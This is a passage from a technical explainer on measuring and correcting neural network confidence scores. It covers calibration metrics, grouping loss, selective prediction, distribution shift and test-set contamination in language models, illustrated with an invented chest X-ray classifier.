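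Disagreement between labelers causes a related problem. If 51 of 100 people choose one answer, a majority label records only that answer. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared temperatures fitted to majority labels with temperatures fitted to the full spread of opinions. Fitting to the full spread gave temperatures about 1.3 times as high for photographs and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The models were fairly small, and some were right only about half the time on a three-way choice, so the exact ratios may not hold for other models. But a score fitted to majority labels is at best the probability of matching the majority, and it can greatly overstate how many people would agree with the answer.

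### Whether newer networks are still overconfident

Guo and colleagues tested older networks, and their finding doesn't hold for image classifiers in general. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues measured 180 models from 16 families. Some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated, notably Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which don't use the convolutions (sliding filters) of earlier image networks. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but somewhat worse calibrated. The amount of data used in the first stage of training made little difference to calibration. One network had an ECE of about 1.8% after temperature scaling whether it was first trained on 1.3 million images or 300 million.

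Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent types of network were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 9.4%, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the Vision Transformer, which left ConvNeXt slightly better calibrated.

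Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause. One possibility is label smoothing, in which developers train a network toward a target such as 0.9 for the correct class instead of 1. Minderer and colleagues showed that label smoothing lowers a network's confidence. In their tests, networks trained without it and then corrected with temperature scaling were better calibrated than networks trained with it.

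Results on everyday photographs are a poor guide to medical images. Hekler and colleagues also tested networks on skin photographs, breast ultrasound, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. On these images, networks with convolutions were better calibrated. The more elaborate corrections had worked best on ImageNet, but temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable on the medical images. On three of the four medical collections, including the chest X-rays, all the methods helped less than on everyday photographs.

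Medical networks can also be underconfident. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), two networks that classify brain tumors on MRI scans were right slightly more often than their scores implied. Applying the best temperature, about 0.62 on average, raised the scores and cut ECE from around 7% to around 2%. The networks for cervical cells also needed a temperature below 1.

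A user who knows only a network's type, age and accuracy can't tell whether its confidence scores are too high or too low. Someone has to measure this on cases like those the network will handle, because a correction fitted to one kind of image can fail on another.

### What ECE gets wrong

The true calibration error can't be measured directly on a test set, because few examples have exactly the same score. Evaluators instead group examples with similar scores into bins, so their estimate depends on which bins they choose.

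Before temperature scaling, the invented network's ECE was 4.7% with either ten or fifteen bins of equal width. After scaling, its "yes" answers have a score of 0.91 and its "no" answers 0.95. With ten bins, all the answers fall in the top bin, from 0.9 to 1. The mean score there is 94.8% and 94% of the answers are right, so ECE is 0.8%. With fifteen bins, a boundary at 0.933 separates the "yes" answers from the "no" answers, and ECE is 5.8%. An evaluator using ten bins would therefore report that temperature scaling had nearly eliminated the calibration error, while one using fifteen would report that scaling had increased the error.

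With ten bins, the overconfident "yes" answers and the underconfident "no" answers partly cancel. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) lists this as one of two errors in binned estimates. The other comes from sampling. Even if a network is perfectly calibrated, the share of right answers in a bin will differ from the mean score by chance, and because ECE counts every gap as positive, these gaps don't cancel out. If such a network were right about 80% of the time in every bin, its ECE would average about 7% with 300 test images spread evenly over fifteen bins, and about 1.2% with 10,000 images.

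Wide bins therefore tend to make ECE too low, and bins with few examples make it too high. Minderer and colleagues found that, in one family of networks, the more accurate members looked worse calibrated when they used few bins. With many bins, the less accurate members looked worse, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy are larger for less accurate networks. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), the upward bias disappears in large samples only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of examples. The paper replaces the bins with a measure based on the order of the scores.

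Several other replacements also estimate an average gap. Some put an equal number of examples in each bin, subtract the expected effect of chance, or average over nearby scores without fixed boundaries. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) fits a correction to one part of the test set and checks on the rest whether it moves the scores in the right direction. If the network is already calibrated, the correction shouldn't help on the new examples, so gaps due to chance no longer accumulate. On average, the estimate is no higher than the true calibration error.

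The comparison used real classifiers' scores with artificial labels, so that the true calibration error was known. On two-class tasks, most methods that fit and measure on the same examples overestimated this error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of the new method. But ordinary ECE with equally filled bins came about as close to the true error as the standard version of V-ECE. The new method's advantage was clearer on tasks with more classes. The new method can also measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately. For the invented network after temperature scaling, the true calibration error of 5.8% consists of 3.3 percentage points from overconfident "yes" answers and 2.5 from underconfident "no" answers.

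A statistical test can show whether the gaps between a network's confidence and its accuracy are larger than chance would produce. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) applied such tests to a range of networks that classify small photographs and rejected the hypothesis of perfect calibration for every one. Hardly any network is perfectly calibrated, though, and with enough examples a test will detect a gap too small to matter, so a user also needs to know the gap's size.

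The CalArena comparison uses the change in the Brier score, which needs no bins, to judge a correction. A low Brier score can come from good calibration or from separating the cases well. But a correction that uses only the network's score adds no information about the patient, so if it lowers the Brier score, it must have improved calibration. ECE is unreliable for this purpose because replacing every score with the overall accuracy would bring ECE close to zero while making the scores useless. In the invented example, the Brier score is 0.057 before correction. Temperature scaling lowers it to 0.053, and using Platt scaling instead lowers it to 0.044.

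The Brier score is still an average over all 10,000 X-rays. A doctor who gets a "yes" with a score of 0.97 needs to know how often "yes" answers with scores near 0.97 were right, and how many such cases there were. If the developers divided the 1,300 "yes" answers by score into fifteen equal groups, each group would have about 87 answers, and a 65% success rate in one group would have a margin of error of plus or minus 10 percentage points.

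## Testing whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones

If the invented network gave every output a score of 0.94, its expected calibration error on the test set would be zero, but the score wouldn't help the doctor decide which answers to trust. A score that helps with that needs resolution, meaning it is higher for answers that are usually right than for answers that are often wrong.

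### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score depends on both calibration and resolution. Here it is the average squared gap between the network's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. A constant forecast of 0.94 is off by 0.06 on the right outputs and by 0.94 on the wrong ones, so its Brier score is

0.94 × 0.06² + 0.06 × 0.94² ≈ 0.056.

Lower scores are better. To see what a Brier score consists of, put all outputs with the same confidence p in one group. Let w be the group's share of all outputs, q the share of the group that is right, and a the overall accuracy. Then

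Brier score = sum of w(p − q)² − sum of w(q − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first sum measures calibration error and is zero if every group's confidence matches how often its predictions are right. The second measures resolution, which is larger when the groups differ more in how often they are right. The last term, usually called uncertainty, depends only on the accuracy, so no choice of confidence scores can change it.

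| Confidence attached to outputs (invented) | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 for every output | 0 | 0 | 0.0564 | 0.0564 |
| Uncorrected: "yes" 0.97, "no" 0.99 | 0.0130 | 0.0122 | 0.0564 | 0.0572 |
| Corrected: "yes" 0.65, "no" 0.98 | 0 | 0.0122 | 0.0564 | 0.0442 |
| Corrected, with "yes" split by chest drain | 0 | 0.0285 | 0.0564 | 0.0279 |

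The uncorrected scores have a slightly worse Brier score than the useless constant, although they do rank "no" answers above the less reliable "yes" answers. Their poor calibration hides their resolution. Correcting them removes the calibration error but leaves resolution exactly where it was. Resolution rises only in the last row, where the score uses a new fact, the chest drain. (Splitting the "no" answers by drain as well would lower the Brier score to 0.024, because all 35 "no" answers on images with a drain are wrong.)

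A Brier score is hard to interpret on its own because, as Varoquaux points out, it isn't an error rate and has no natural scale. A score of 0.15 could be the best possible result on a task whose outcomes depend heavily on chance, or a bad result on an easy task.

### What a calibrated score can hide

After correction, every "yes" from the invented network has a score of 0.65, whether the image shows a drain (where a "yes" is always right) or not (where it is right 29% of the time). The error that remains when cases with the same calibrated score have different true frequencies is the grouping loss. With the Brier score, it is the average squared gap between the calibrated score and the true frequency. Of the "yes" answers, 51.15% are on images with a drain, where the gap is 34.62 points, and 48.85% are on images without one, where it is 36.25 points. This gives

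0.5115 × 0.3462² + 0.4885 × 0.3625² ≈ 0.125.

The square root of 0.125 is about 0.35, so the calibrated score is typically off by about 35 points. "Yes" answers make up 13% of all outputs, and 13% of 0.125 is 0.016, which is how much the Brier score fell when the drain was introduced.

The 0.125 is a minimum. If something else visible in the X-rays also affects how often a "yes" is right, the true frequencies vary more than this split shows. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) uses the same reasoning to find a lower bound on the grouping loss of real networks. Calculating the exact value would require the true probability for every image, which nobody has. But anyone with labels can divide images with similar scores into regions and count how often the network is right in each.

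The researchers split the images into two halves. On the first half, a decision tree (a program that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions) used the numbers the network computes just before its answer to find regions with different success rates. The researchers then measured the success rates of those regions on the other half, so that chance patterns in the first half would not count. They also subtracted two amounts that would inflate the estimate. One came from chance differences between regions with few images. The other came from grouping slightly different scores into one bin, since those scores may deserve different probabilities anyway.

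They applied this to networks trained on ImageNet, using 30,000 pictures of familiar objects in unfamiliar forms such as paintings, tattoos and origami. Two of the networks, ViT B-16 and ConvNeXt Tiny, were right on 30.1% and 29.0% of the pictures, and recalibration reduced the calibration error of both to almost nothing. Judged by accuracy and calibration alone, the two seemed about equally trustworthy. But their grouping losses were still at least 0.021 and 0.039 respectively, which means their calibrated scores were typically off by at least 14 and 20 percentage points.

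On ordinary ImageNet photographs, none of the estimates exceeded 0.003. A language model that sorts questions by topic showed the same pattern, with no detectable grouping loss on topics it had been trained on and at least 0.015 on new ones. Perez-Lebel and colleagues conclude that grouping loss is larger on unfamiliar inputs. That seems right for these networks, but a low estimate is only weak evidence that grouping loss is small, because the tree may have missed the regions that matter. The chest X-ray network that the drain example is based on did much worse on patients without drains, even in its ordinary test set.

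Grouping loss also covers only what the network could have learned from its input. A recent biopsy doesn't show on an X-ray, so its effect counts as irreducible chance for the network, even though the doctor can read about the biopsy in the patient's file.

### Answering only the most confident cases

A hospital could let the network answer only the cases with the highest scores and send the rest to a radiologist. Researchers call this selective prediction. Coverage is the share of cases the network answers. Plotting the error rate on those cases against coverage shows how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. If every case has the same score, the hospital can only choose cases at random, so the curve stays flat at 6%.

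| Cases the invented network answers | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" answers only | 87% | 150 | 1.7% |
| "No" answers and 665 "yes" answers picked at random | 93.65% | about 380 | 4.1% |
| "No" answers and the 665 "yes" answers with a drain | 93.65% | 150 | 1.6% |
| Everything | 100% | 600 | 6% |

The second and third rows have the same coverage, but a score that accounts for the drain avoids about 230 errors. A perfect score would rank all 9,400 right answers above the wrong ones, so there would be no errors until coverage passed 94%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far real networks fall short of this ideal. Poor ranking can cause part of the shortfall, but so can cases that are unpredictable from the input, a network too simple for the task, and noise from a finite test set.

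The error rate on accepted cases does not show which kinds of errors remain. In the first row, all 150 remaining errors are missed collapsed lungs, probably the errors the hospital most wants to avoid. The rate is also an average, so it can misstate the risk for an individual patient. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the rate may be useful for telling a patient how likely an accepted prediction is to be wrong. But if the invented hospital accepted every answer with a corrected score above 0.6, it would accept them all and tell every patient that the risk of error was 6%, although the risk for patients with a "yes" is 35%.

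*Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (Das, Dasgupta and Dutta, 2025) tests selective prediction, in which a network passes its least certain cases to a person. The network classifies viruses used to carry genes into a patient's cells by what they carry, and a mistake could set off an immune reaction. On 310 validation cases, recalibration raised accuracy from 83.2% to 83.5%. Passing on the least certain 34.5% of cases left an error rate of 6.9% on the rest, compared with 16.8% on all cases before recalibration. These figures imply that the network had been right on about 70 of the 107 cases it passed on, so people had to review many correct predictions to achieve the lower error rate. About 14 errors remained among the 203 accepted cases, and the 95% interval for that error rate runs from about 4% to 11%.

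### Measuring the whole curve

A hospital has to pick one threshold, but researchers comparing methods usually want a single number that covers all thresholds. The simplest is the AUC with right and wrong answers as the two classes. It is the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. For the invented network, the AUC is 50% with a constant score, 83% with the corrected scores, and 87% when the scores also take the drain into account for "yes" answers.

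This AUC does not measure how many errors the network makes. A method that makes a network less accurate can raise the AUC if the extra errors are easy to spot. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, therefore recommend the area under the error-coverage curve, or AURC, which averages the error rate on accepted cases over all levels of coverage. In their comparison on two collections of small photographs, ConfidNet, which trains an addition to the network to estimate confidence, separated right from wrong answers better than a rival method. But the rival made the network more accurate and had the better AURC.

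Traub and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that study, later found that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. A wrong answer near the top of the ranking raises the error rate at almost every level of coverage, and most of all when the network has accepted only a few cases. Among 10,000 answers, an error in first place adds about 14 times as much to AURC as one in the middle. In one test, four confident errors out of 446 had a large effect on the result, and AURC gave the better score to the method with lower accuracy and worse ranking. The photographs that produced the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled.

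They propose dividing the errors among accepted cases by the number of all cases, including those the network passes on. The area under the new curve, AUGRC, is the share of cases with an undetected error, averaged over all levels of coverage. With accuracy a and the AUC above written as R,

AUGRC = (1 − R) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

With AUGRC, an error ranked first counts only twice as much as one ranked in the middle. For the invented network, AUGRC falls from 3.0% with a constant score to 1.1% with the corrected scores and 0.9% with the drain. A perfect ranking would give 0.2%. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six collections of images, so which method appears to detect errors best may depend on the measure.

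### Whether elaborate methods beat the softmax score

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the plain softmax score. Some train an extra part of the network to predict the network's mistakes. Others measure how far an image is from the training images. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through the network many times, with different random parts switched off each time, and averages the results.

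Jaeger and colleagues tested such methods on familiar images and on several kinds of changed ones. None of the methods from the literature beat the softmax baselines (the plain score and its average over 50 dropout runs) across the whole range. The main exception was images from classes the network had never seen, where some of the other methods did best.

Using AUGRC as the measure, Traub and colleagues also found that no method consistently beat the plain softmax score, though dropout averaging improved it in most settings. On slides of tissue that may contain cancer, for example, dropout averaging reduced undetected errors from 0.81% to 0.56%. A method called DeepGamblers, which learns during training when to withhold a prediction, reduced them to 0.35%. But on slides that differed from the training slides, DeepGamblers had 12.4% undetected errors, compared with 9.1% for plain softmax.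 A hospital that chose DeepGamblers for its results on familiar slides could therefore have had more undetected errors on unfamiliar ones.

Neither study included ensembles, which average the scores of several separately trained networks. Rabanser and Papernot tested ensembles of five networks on photographs in 100 classes and found that they came closer to the perfect ranking than the other methods they compared. This makes sense because disagreement between networks adds information, as it did for the two equally accurate X-ray networks described earlier. The drawback is having to train and run five networks.

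*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) helps explain why many other additions achieve so little. It examines the popular method of rotating, blurring or brightening an image slightly and checking whether the answer changes. On clean images, this method detected errors less well than the softmax score in every model family tested. For one group of networks, its AUC was 0.057 lower and it needed 8 to 15 times as much computation.

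They also proved that a small change to the image can flip the answer only if the winning logit's lead over the runner-up is at most √2 times the distance the logits move. The softmax score already reflects that lead, so the check is mostly redundant. The distance adds little: among images with similar leads, it predicted errors with an AUC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. The check did add information on noisy images and on images altered to fool the network, where the softmax score is unreliable.

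Distance from the training images has a similar problem. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), adding such a distance to two confidence measures made error detection worse, although this was a single training run. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found that the softmax score already captures most of the information such measures give about how well the classes separate. But an image can be unusual for its predicted class in ways that don't affect the score. Their detector measures this, and it helped most where the softmax score was weakest.

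The plain score is a sensible default on cases like those in the test set, and anyone who replaces it should show an improvement on the cases they care about. The alternatives rarely beat it, but it could still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, because all the scores may lack the same information.

### What recalibration can change

Temperature scaling never changes which class the network chooses, and in a two-class task it doesn't change the order of the confidence scores either. If a hospital using such a two-class network refers the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence scores, it will refer the same patients before and after scaling.

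With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how predictions rank by their top scores. Suppose one image has logits of 2, 1 and −10, and another has 2, 0 and 0. Their top scores are 0.73 and 0.79, so the second ranks higher. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 changes the top scores to 0.62 and 0.58, so the first now ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot report that such changes can improve the ranking a little, but in their tests temperature scaling improved calibration and left the gap to the perfect ranking almost unchanged.

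Dividing the logits by a temperature before applying softmax can also reduce ties caused by rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a very high softmax score may round to exactly 1. In tests by Jaeger and colleagues, about 82% of one accurate network's scores rounded to 1 at the usual 32-bit precision. The chance that a right answer outranked a wrong one was 86%, compared with 95% at 64-bit precision.

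Other corrections can make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, erases any useful order within a bin. Perez-Lebel and colleagues proved that recalibration based only on the score can never reduce grouping loss. The loss stays the same if different scores remain different, and it can grow if the correction gives some of them the same value.

A formula that uses only the old score has the same limit, however elaborate it is. Das and colleagues rank their virus predictions by a geometric distance between the calibrated probabilities and complete certainty. In their formula, this distance depends only on the top probability, so both put the cases in the same order. The fall in errors came from passing on uncertain cases, which the hospital could do with the calibrated score alone.

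Recalibration is still useful for choosing a cutoff for review. If the doctor wants to review every answer with less than a 90% chance of being right, she would review nothing based on the uncorrected scores of 0.97 and 0.99, but every "yes" based on the corrected ones.

Developers can test whether a score omits useful information by training a second model to predict when the network is right. If the second model predicts this better than the score does on new cases, the score is missing something useful. For the invented network, a second model given the X-rays could detect the chest drains. But a correction that uses only the logits gives two patients with identical logits the same score, even if one had a biopsy yesterday and the other didn't.

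## Checking whether the case resembles the test data

Every estimate so far assumes that the doctor's patient comes from the same population as the patients in the test set. If the patient doesn't, there is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases the network was tested on and those it is used on. Neither validation accuracy nor its margin of error can reveal a shift, because both are calculated only from the test cases.

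With X for the image and Y for the correct answer, as before,

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X),

and either factor can change. The first is how common each kind of image is, and the second is how likely each answer is to be correct for a given image.

Portable machines are an example of the first. In the invented test set, 200 of the 635 "yes" answers without a drain came from portable machines. Of those 200, 20% were right, compared with 33% of the other 435. At a hospital where portable machines account for 80% of such answers, a "yes" would be right about 23% of the time instead of 29%, even if a "yes" on any given image were as likely to be right as before.

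The second factor can change if hospitals treat patients differently. In the invented test set, every X-ray with a chest drain showed a collapsed lung. If another hospital leaves drains in for two days after the lung has healed, 300 of every 1,000 X-rays with a drain might come from patients whose lung has healed. If healed and collapsed lungs look the same on these X-rays, the network will presumably answer "yes" to 95% of both, as it did for images with a drain in the test. Of those 950 "yes" answers, 665 will be right and 285 wrong, so a "yes" for an X-ray with a drain will be right 70% of the time, compared with 100% in the test.

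A change in the base rate, as at the screening clinic, usually alters both factors. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from web searches, may be an example of a changed relation. Keevers recounts that it predicted outbreaks accurately for several years and then suddenly got their timing and intensity wrong. Testing it on held-out data from the accurate years couldn't have revealed that this would happen.

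### A test set rebuilt by the same recipe

A shift can occur even when researchers carefully try to collect new cases in the same way as the old ones. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave crowd workers nearly the same task as the original workers. They then chose 10,000 photographs that the workers had matched to their class about as often as they matched the original test photographs.

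Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs. The model that did best on the old photographs dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, far below the 95% interval around its old score, which was 82.5% to 83.2%.

Sampling error could explain about one point of the drop in accuracy on the new photographs. The models ranked almost the same on both sets, and each extra point on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new one. This is evidence against blaming the drop on years of tuning models on the same test photographs, because the newest models should then have gained little on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, though they couldn't say why. They also couldn't rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

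The researchers did show how much the choice of photographs matters. When they used only photographs that at least 70% of workers had matched to the class, average accuracy was 3.2 points below the old level. With the ten photographs in each class that workers matched most often, it was 2.1 points above. The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets by hand, so a detail of how they chose among correctly labeled photographs changed average accuracy by 14 points. A hospital that follows the developers' protocol could likewise find that the invented network's accuracy differs from 94% by much more than half a point.

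### Confidence scores after a shift

A fall in accuracy would do less harm if the network's confidence fell with it. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether it does by distorting photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. They fitted temperature scaling to ordinary photographs, as developers normally do, and then measured expected calibration error on the distorted ones.

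| Expected calibration error on distorted photographs | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 12.7% | 28.8% or more | 10.2% | 16.4% or more |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% or more | 7.2% | 12.9% or more |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% or more | 3.2% | 5.3% or more |

Temperature scaling still helped on these photographs, but much less as the distortion grew. A temperature that suits the old data stays the same when the gap between confidence and accuracy widens. On a third task, predicting clicks on advertisements, the researchers replaced some of the input categories at random, and temperature scaling raised the median error from 9.7% to 11.3%. Ensembles performed best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten.

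Hekler and colleagues found that three recent networks were underconfident on ordinary photographs, but that their calibration error fell as the photographs became more distorted. Distortion raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancelled the underconfidence. Correcting the networks on ordinary photographs could therefore make their calibration worse on distorted ones. For one network, EVA, temperature scaling increased the calibration error by 1.8 points at the second-highest strength of distortion and by 3.4 points at the highest.

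This advantage disappeared when the researchers adapted such networks to photographs of skin lesions. Calibration error rose with the error rate, as in older networks. They suggest that the networks are robust on everyday photographs because they were trained on vast numbers of similar images, and hospitals rarely have that many medical images.

Other recent results are also mixed. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that older tests of distribution shift have become easier for models trained on web images. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) compared two families of large image models under changes such as blurring and compression. Larger models were more robust in the DINOv2 family but generally less robust in the CLIP family.

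*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on satellite images with added cloud. At one level of cloud, the average calibration error was 40% for models pretrained on satellite images and 24% for general-purpose ones. Temperature scaling fitted to clear images made calibration very slightly worse for both. So although large pretrained models seem to have narrowed the gap for everyday photographs, a user with specialized images can't assume the same.

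### Equal accuracy, unequal failures

Networks with the same validation accuracy can also differ in how accurate they are after the same shift in the data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of one network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the network's starting values. Each copy classified about 75.9% of ordinary photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across the copies. On heavily pixelated photographs, their average accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

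The researchers call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data. Which of these networks it produces is more or less down to chance, and the differences between them start to matter when the data change. The researchers distinguish this from problems in the data. One skin-cancer network, for example, relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. Using the ink improves accuracy on those photographs, so retraining the network with another seed probably wouldn't help. With underspecification, identically trained networks fail in different ways, and some may hardly fail at all.

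More training data did not remove the problem. A larger network pretrained on 300 million photographs was right 86.2% of the time, and the accuracy of its copies again differed by about 0.1 points. On photographs with strongly altered contrast, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 1.9 points.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same in a medical network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies, and the copies' performance varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two copies had confidence scores that were almost equally well calibrated for the four familiar cameras but clearly differed in calibration for the new one. A hospital whose type of camera was missing from the training data should therefore test the exact copy it will use, and test again if the supplier retrains the network.

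### High confidence far from the training data

A neural network can be highly confident about an input unlike anything it was trained on. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a common type, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU is a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

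The argument starts with an input x and multiplies all its numbers by a growing factor α, which moves the input along a straight line away from the origin. As long as the same units stay at zero, the network only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds constants. Each pattern of zero and nonzero units holds in one region of the input space. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't come back to it. Beyond some value of α, the input therefore stays in one region for good, where the logit for class k is

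z_k = α s_k + a_k,

with s_k and a_k fixed. The class with the largest s_k eventually wins, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. Its softmax score is

1 / ( 1 + sum over other classes k of exp( −α(s_top − s_k) + a_k − a_top ) ),

and as α grows, every exponential shrinks to zero and the score approaches 1.

For two classes with logits 0.3α + 1 and 0.1α + 2, the top score is 0.95 at α = 20, where the logits are 7 and 4. It rises to 0.9999 at α = 50, where they are 16 and 7. Temperature scaling only delays this rise. With a temperature of 10, the score is 0.71 at α = 50, but it is above 0.9999 again by α = 500.

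The proof relies on the mild assumption that no two classes depend on the input in exactly the same way within a region. A more important limit is that pixels can't be brighter than white, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to X-rays. It also doesn't apply directly to many newer networks, because they use other kinds of unit.

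Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on real images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles, averaged 95% confidence on its own test photographs. It still averaged 80% on pictures of house numbers, for which every available answer is wrong, and 83% on random noise. Training the network to be unsure about noise lowered its average confidence to 26% on house numbers and 10% on noise, but on photographs of classrooms it stayed at about 74%. For a network trained on house numbers instead, the same method cut confidence on the classrooms from 72% to 15%. The researchers observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images are similar in structure to the training images.

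### Test questions in the training data

A test can also overstate accuracy because its cases are too similar to the training data. If one X-ray of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set, the network may do better on the second than it would on a new patient. Language models train on text from across the web, which can include the test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways the questions can get into the training data, including copied test files, blog posts that discuss the solutions, and developers who add the questions on purpose. Removing exact copies isn't enough, because paraphrases can remain.

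In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for leaked test questions in four base models, which are language models before their final training as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted a test question as leaked if the model wrote out both the question and its recorded answer without having been shown either. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their reference solutions, and in one case copied a typing error. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%.

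Marking every leaked question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 tests from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first to last of the four models. The 68.6% may be too low an estimate for new questions, since ERNIE might have answered some of the leaked ones correctly without having seen them. Judging by the published figures for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it was right on about 92% of the questions it had recited and 86% of the rest. Even the 86% may be too high for new questions, because a model can have trained on a question without reciting it in this experiment.

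Testing a model on new questions gives a more direct answer. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues wrote a new version of GSM8K in 2024, and that some models did up to 8% worse on it than on the original. Qin and colleagues reran a comparison in which small changes to 89 familiar programming tasks lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the changes made the tasks harder.

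Leaks distort scores more than rankings. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 47 public models and found that leaks had mostly raised scores by similar amounts. Except for ERNIE, the rankings therefore remain useful for choosing between models. But someone judging a single answer needs to know how often the model is right on new questions, which an inflated score overstates even if the ranking is correct. Some tests now add new questions regularly, though *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that a recently published test isn't necessarily free of leaks.

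### Spotting an unfamiliar case

A doctor can first check, without using the network, whether her case resembles the test data. If the developers tested only adults and her patient is six, she can learn little about this patient from the 94% accuracy. The same is true if the test set didn't include her ward or type of machine. This check works only if the developers describe their test set in enough detail and she thinks of the difference that matters.

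A program can also check the image itself. One kind of detector flags an image if the network's confidence is low. Another saves the numbers that the network computes internally for its training images, measures how far a new image's numbers are from them, and flags the image if the distance is above a cutoff. If developers set the cutoff so that it flags 5% of ordinary test images, radiologists will have to review about 50 of every 1,000 ordinary X-rays, as well as the unfamiliar ones that the detector flags.

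*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that neither kind of detector tests whether an input comes from a different population. The first tests whether the network's confidence is low, but the CIFAR-10 network often gave house numbers high confidence. The second tests whether the network's internal numbers are unusual, and it fails if the network never learned the features that distinguish unfamiliar images. For example, an X-ray network trained only on adults may have no internal measure of body size, so its internal numbers for a child's image could resemble those for adults. The best way to measure distance also depends on what the unfamiliar images look like, which developers usually can't know in advance.

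A network's internal numbers can contain information that the confidence score lacks. In the satellite experiments, *Beyond Accuracy* found that changes in these numbers tracked the loss of calibration under cloud, but nobody has yet shown that using them leads to better probabilities.

Even a perfect detector would only show whether a case is unfamiliar. The network may still be right about an unusual image or often wrong about familiar ones. The doctor's patient without a drain resembles thousands of images in the test set, but a "yes" for patients like her is right only 29% of the time.

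### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital can quickly collect thousands of new X-rays, but finding the correct answer for each one is slow. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate accuracy from the images alone. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a simple method:

1. On the labeled test set, find the confidence threshold for which the share of scores below it equals the error rate. For a network that is wrong on 6% of images, that is the threshold with 6% of scores below it.
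2. Run the network on the new, unlabeled images.
3. Use the share of new scores below the threshold as the estimated error rate. If it is 9%, the estimated accuracy is 91%.

In experiments, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The threshold does not identify which answers are wrong, and the method depends on the link between low scores and errors staying the same.

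Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Accuracy on the new cases is

sum over images x of P(x) × P( Y = f(x) | x ),

and unlabeled images reveal only the first factor. At the hospital that leaves drains in longer, the network could see the same pictures as at a hospital that removes them at once, and give the same answers with the same scores, but more of its answers would be wrong. No calculation on the pictures and scores could tell the two hospitals apart.

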